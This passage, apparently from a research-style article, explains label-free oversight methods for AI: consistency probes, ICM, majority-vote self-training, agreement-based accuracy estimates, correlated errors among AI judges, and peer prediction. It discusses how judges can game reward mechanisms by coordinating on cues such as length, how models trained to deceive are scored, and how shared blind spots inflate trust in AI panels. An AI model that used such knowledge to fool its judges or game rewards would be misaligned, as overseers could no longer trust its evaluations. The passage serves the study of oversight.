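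$$L = (p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the uninformative solution of assigning 0.5 to both. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the total is zero whenever one probability is 1 and the other is 0, regardless of which should be 1.

A probe that gets every answer backwards therefore also has a perfect score. Wen, Ankner and colleagues got around this by reporting whichever direction was more accurate, but that requires true labels. A probe could also score perfectly by tracking something other than correctness, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen with CCS.

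Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for labels that are consistent and also easy for the model to predict from one another. It gives a set of labels D this score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum is the mutual predictability. The method computes it by hiding one label at a time and measuring how likely the model is to predict that label from the rest. I(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to them.

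The paper illustrates this with two comparisons of harmlessness, one between honesty and lying and the other between writing correct code and cheating on its tests. Each comparison is stated in both directions, which gives four statements and 16 ways to label them true or false. Only four of these labellings are consistent. Two of the four don't fit a single concept, because they favour, for instance, honesty in one comparison and cheating in the other. The remaining two are the correct labels and their exact reverse. Both are equally consistent, but the model assigns a higher probability to the correct set because it has learned what "harmless" means.

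The number of possible label sets is far too large to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical connection to those it has already labelled.
3. The model labels this example after reading the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest U.
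5. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still accept, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on and for larger falls.
6. It repeats the process, sometimes returning to earlier examples to correct them.

The team then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels, without using any human ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on recorded labels and with CCS:

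| Task | Recorded labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging whether answers are truthful | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Predicting an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The recorded labels for the third task were single human judgments, which ICM beat. The gender result is the most relevant to tasks that people can't grade. The correct answers came from the writers' own profiles, and ICM reached about 80% compared with 60% for people, so human ability did not limit its labels.

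Without its logical consistency term, ICM did only moderately worse on the truthfulness task, but on the helpfulness task it almost always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The term mainly rules out such shortcuts, while most of the useful information comes from the model's existing knowledge.

This dependence is also the method's main weakness. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because the model had no information about this preference. A developer whose standards for a good research report differ from those the model applies would have a similar problem. The labels could be coherent and still describe the wrong quality, so the researchers say that people would still have to check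 how the model interprets its instructions.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers used ICM labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from a production-grade reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which was presumably trained on human labels. The test is good evidence that ICM can replace human labels in ordinary training, but it couldn't show whether the new assistant was better on questions that people misjudge.

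### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In most of these benchmarks, truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, about half the answers are correct, and every question has an answer that the model can give. The team built datasets that each lacked one of these features. They tested CCS, several other probes, and a method that needs less compute than ICM and that earlier work had found about as accurate. They did not test ICM itself.

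In the first test, the prompts for some maths problems mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the verb tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than two. Nearly all the methods labelled political statements by their leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. A judge of research reports might similarly respond to confidence or prestige instead of accuracy.

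In the second test, all or nearly all the training examples were of one kind. When 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a safe command above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on easy labelled questions from another subject reached 87% with a large model but only 67% with a small one. Imbalance didn't always hurt, though. On maths problems, some probes did as well or better when every solution in the training data was wrong.

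The third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident on the maths and unsure on the opinions, but every method was roughly equally confident on both. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture isn't very realistic.

No technique performed consistently well on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or adding some training on easy labelled questions, helped only partly. The team could measure these failures because they had true labels for the test items. They warn that in real use a method might fail without the developer knowing, for example when the developer relies on it to detect an AI's illegal actions that people wouldn't notice.

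### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also use consistency directly as a reward signal, without knowing the correct answer. In the simplest version, a model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem with 12 in 45% of its attempts and with 15, the correct answer, in 35%. With enough attempts, 12 wins the vote. Training then rewards 12, which makes it more common and the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question, training on the majority answer drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often on harder questions, so the reward is least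 reliable where people most need help.

Even so, the method often works at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model this way on three sets of problems. With two of the sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained on correct answers. With the third, it kept pace until somewhere between 400 and 600 training steps, and then its accuracy collapsed.

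Training can still work when many majority votes are wrong, because each step combines updates from a large batch of problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels mostly cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, but their effects add up if they push it in the same direction.

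They demonstrated this by deliberately corrupting correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the expected direction of training unchanged. Flipping 20% by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones reduced its similarity to the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means identical. At about 30%, the similarity was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly against the correct direction. Whether the errors were random or systematic mattered far more than how many there were.

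Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of majority voting behaved like random ones on the maths problems they studied. But 20 steps of training on correct answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard maths test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority voting raised it only to 77.2%. The researchers expect voting to do worse in subjects with widespread misconceptions, where the errors would push in the same direction.

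The collapse happens because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum reward. In the run that collapsed, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer each time. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that training leads to this solution because a shift towards one answer can raise the reward on every problem at once, whereas learning to solve one problem raises it only on that problem. In that study, removing the shared shift prevented the collapse.

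How long a model improves before it collapses depends mostly on what it had learned beforehand. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence. These rewards reinforce the answers a model already favors, so they help when its more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical training, though it later worked on another model once that model had been trained on more mathematics and on worked reasoning.

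Developers can ignore close votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Without such a set, a developer could still spot the extreme collapse, because the model would give the same answer to unrelated questions. But a model that became confidently wrong on only the hardest questions might not show this sign, and its reward would keep rising.

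## Agreement between judges: estimating accuracy with no labels at all

A model that agrees with itself may just be repeating a mistake, so agreement between separate judges seems like better evidence. If the judges err independently, their agreement rates are enough to calculate each one's accuracy without any known correct answers, but AI judges' errors are far from independent.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

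Suppose judges A, B and C each mark the same claims true or false. Each judge errs as often on true claims as on false ones, and one judge's mistakes have no bearing on another's. Their agreement then follows the same formula as a signal's agreement with people, with p for each judge's accuracy:

$$\text{agreement}_{AB} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

It helps to rescale this as c = 2 × agreement − 1, which is 0 for two judges who flip coins and 1 for two who always agree. The equation then becomes:

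$$c_{AB} = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$$

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying A's two values of c and dividing by the value for B and C leaves only A:

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{AB} \times c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

Suppose judges A, B and C have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The developer sees only that A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of c are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.64, and the square root of that is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

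The other square root, −0.8, would make A only 10% accurate. If all three judges reversed every verdict, they would agree exactly as often, so the developer has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces methods of this kind to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published theirs in 1979. Their model lets a judge make some mistakes more often than others. Each judge has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each correct answer. A typical calculation goes like this:

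1. Guess the correct answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's confusion matrix from those guesses.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is, which gives reliable judges more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a diagnostic test for a disease that has no perfect test. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) cites several of their methods.

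Researchers now apply the Dawid-Skene model to AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to estimate how uncertain a panel's verdict is on each item. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine two AI classifiers. Two judges provide only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies, but this study also had 400 human labels to anchor its estimates. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the model sorts outputs into fixed classes, so if quality varies continuously, some error remains however many items the judges grade.

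### What a shared blind spot does to the estimate

Now suppose that all three judges are wrong together on a fifth of the claims, perhaps because those claims are false but persuasive or true but surprising. On the rest, they behave as before. They always agree on the shared fifth, so their agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%. The formula gives:

| Judge | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
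|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 72% |
| B | 85% | 64% |
| C | 78% | 56% |

The blind spot made every judge less accurate and every estimate higher.

A better formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose the shared fifth were easy claims that all three judges got right. If true and false claims are equally common in that fifth, the pattern of votes would be the same as with the blind spot. A's true accuracy would be 92% with the easy claims and 72% with the blind spot, but the developer couldn't tell from the votes which was the case.

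A fourth judge, D, allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they all are, c(A,B) × c(C,D) should equal c(A,C) × c(B,D). A mismatch shows that they are not all independent, but we can't tell from the mismatch whether easy claims or a blind spot caused it.

Like extra human graders, extra judges with the same blind spot can't correct it, so the accuracy of the panel's majority can't exceed 80%. Unanimous verdicts become less trustworthy as the panel grows. Ten judges who are each 80% accurate outside the blind spot will all be right on about 11% of the claims outside it, or about 9% of all claims. They will all be wrong on the 20% of claims inside it. About 70% of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong, so a developer who trained only on those verdicts would train mostly on errors.

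### How similar AI judges' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the team's measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

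$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions should agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent. If they agree on 91% instead, CAPA is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

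The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models right or wrong without an answer key, and their marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Much of this was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Choosing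 a judge other than the model under test therefore doesn't remove favouritism. These results are correlations and rely on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, so they don't show how much judges' errors overlap on long reports.

Later studies express the overlap as a number of effective votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

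$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise in the panel's error rate, but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used it on judges from seven model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with leading commercial ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that labels products for online shops.

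| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three invented judges with the blind spot have an average error correlation of about 0.45, which is within the range seen in real panels.

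Kohli gave the nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

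The Dawid-Skene method didn't fix this. It scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote, and on three other datasets it closed at most about a tenth of the gap.

The correct answers in the sentence task were majority votes of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a test of response quality that has fixed answers.

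The three commercial models are the most worrying case. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that this overlap hardly changed when they allowed for how hard the items were for the open models. They didn't identify the cause.

### Paying judges to be honest

So far we have assumed that judges report what they think. A judge trained for reward might instead report whatever scores well, and without correct answers there is no obvious standard to score it against. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards each judge based on how its reports relate to other judges' reports. The aim is to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no judge can gain by misreporting while the others are honest.

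Paying judges simply for agreeing would fail, because they could all say "good" every time. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh that avoids this:

1. Two judges each grade several reports, without knowing which one is the bonus report.
2. A judge earns 1 point if both give the bonus report the same grade.
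3. The judge loses 1 point if its grade on another report matches its peer's grade on a third, unrelated report.

The penalty removes the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two honest judges both say "good" 40% of the time and both say "bad" 30% of the time, so they agree on 70% of reports. Each says "good" 55% of the time overall, so their grades on unrelated reports match 50.5% of the time. The expected payment is 0.70 − 0.505, or 0.195 points. Other strategies compare as follows:

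| What the two judges do | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.195 |
| Both always say "good" | 0 |
| One reports honestly and the other reverses every grade | −0.195 |
| Both reverse every grade | 0.195 |

The mechanism assumes that the reports are similar in kind and independent of one another, that each judge uses one strategy throughout, and that the judges' honest opinions tend to agree. It also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which the grades carry no information about the reports. If one judge always says "good", the other receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to read the reports. Such equilibria always exist in peer prediction, but this mechanism rewards them less than honesty. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the original 2005 mechanism could reward other equilibria more than telling the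 truth.

The more serious problem is a cue that every judge can see with little effort, such as length. Suppose both judges call the longer half of the reports good and the shorter half bad. They always agree on the bonus report and match on unrelated reports half the time, so each earns 0.5, more than twice what honest judges earn. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that if judges can coordinate on such a cue, no mechanism that uses only their answers, without prior knowledge of how their opinions are related, can guarantee that honesty earns the most.

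They recommend comparing a random sample of grades with a trusted grader's and paying a flat rate for the rest. This needed fewer trusted grades than combining spot checks with any of the applicable peer-prediction mechanisms they examined. It also made honesty each judge's best choice, whatever the other judges did.

Even a perfect mechanism would only ensure that judges report what they believe. Judges who share a misconception would agree on it and be highly rewarded for it.

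### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used three judge models of about 7 billion parameters each to assess a fourth model's answers. For each pair of judges, a two-by-two table counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts. The judges' rewards are based on the table's determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If a judge always gives the same verdict, one row is empty and the determinant is zero. The judges then adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to increase their rewards.

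On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the majority vote reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. Some of that gain came from weak judges catching up with the best one, which had scored 82.9% alone. On GPQA, a much harder set of four-option science questions, the method scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It was still the best method tested, but the judges apparently had little knowledge for it to elicit.

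The proof assumes that judges err independently given the true answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that the models run separately. Running separately stops judges from copying one another, but it doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. Every judge in Kohli's panel also gave its own verdict.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended the idea to free-form answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first alone and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

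$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{target answer} \mid \text{source answer}) - \log P(\text{target answer})$$

The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict what others will say, including their mistakes, whereas a misleading answer makes others' answers harder to predict.

In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on answers ranked by these scores. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on an ordinary judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The scores also separated honest from deceptive participants better when the expert was smaller relative to them, perhaps because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies more on what it reads.

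This is promising for supervising models stronger than any available judge, but the results varied a lot. Across subjects, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some labels.

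The method can also fail when deception is common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honesty scored higher than deception when one participant was deceptive, but deception scored higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honesty still scored higher with two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. The models were instructed to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most participants honestly believe the same wrong answer.

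Related scores based on mutual information, which measures how much a text reveals about an independent reference text, may be useful because they resist manipulation. Padding or rewording an answer without adding information can't increase its mutual information with the reference. When Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, AI judges matched human ratings best but were easier to manipulate. In an extreme case from *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), AI judges that could see the source article gave human-written news summaries an average of 0.23 and summaries with invented conspiracy theories 0.70. However, an answer can also share information with the reference by repeating a popular mistake that the reference contains.

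### Making errors less alike

Using judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the judges came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

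Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six commercial ones, which raised the panel's effective number of independent votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three commercial models from different developers reached 93.3% alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. A judge that flips a coin has uncorrelated errors but adds no information, so low correlation isn't enough to make a judge useful.

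Giving judges different evidence addresses a more likely cause of shared errors. If three judges read the same persuasive report, it can mislead all three. Instead, one judge could read the report, another could open the cited papers without seeing the report's conclusions, and a third could rerun the statistics. Their mistakes would then have fewer causes in common, although a flawed paper could still mislead more than one of them. Kohli's experiments changed only how the judges handled the same evidence. Rewording the instructions made no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These results are a reason to try different evidence, but they don't show that it works.

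Evaluators can use a few items with known answers to measure how much any panel's errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues use about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule. That is a small sample for measuring overlap between accurate judges, who might each make only eight or nine errors on 100 items. Even with 400 items, the 95% interval for the three commercial models' correlation was 0.42 to 0.68. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* finds that using such labels to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using them to remove its less accurate members.

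The average correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a group of judges failed together on a fifth of the items, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel then appeared to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, although even its most widely supported verdicts were right only 79% of the time. Developers should also check which judges fail together and on which items.

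A sample of 100 known-answer items would be plenty to expose the blind spot the three judges share. All three would be wrong together on about 20 items, whereas the accuracies estimated from agreement (91%, 85% and 78%) imply fewer than one. But this works only if the sample includes claims from the blind spot. If the items all came from the other four fifths of the claims, A would score about 90%, close to the 91% estimated from agreement, and the developer would take the match as confirmation.
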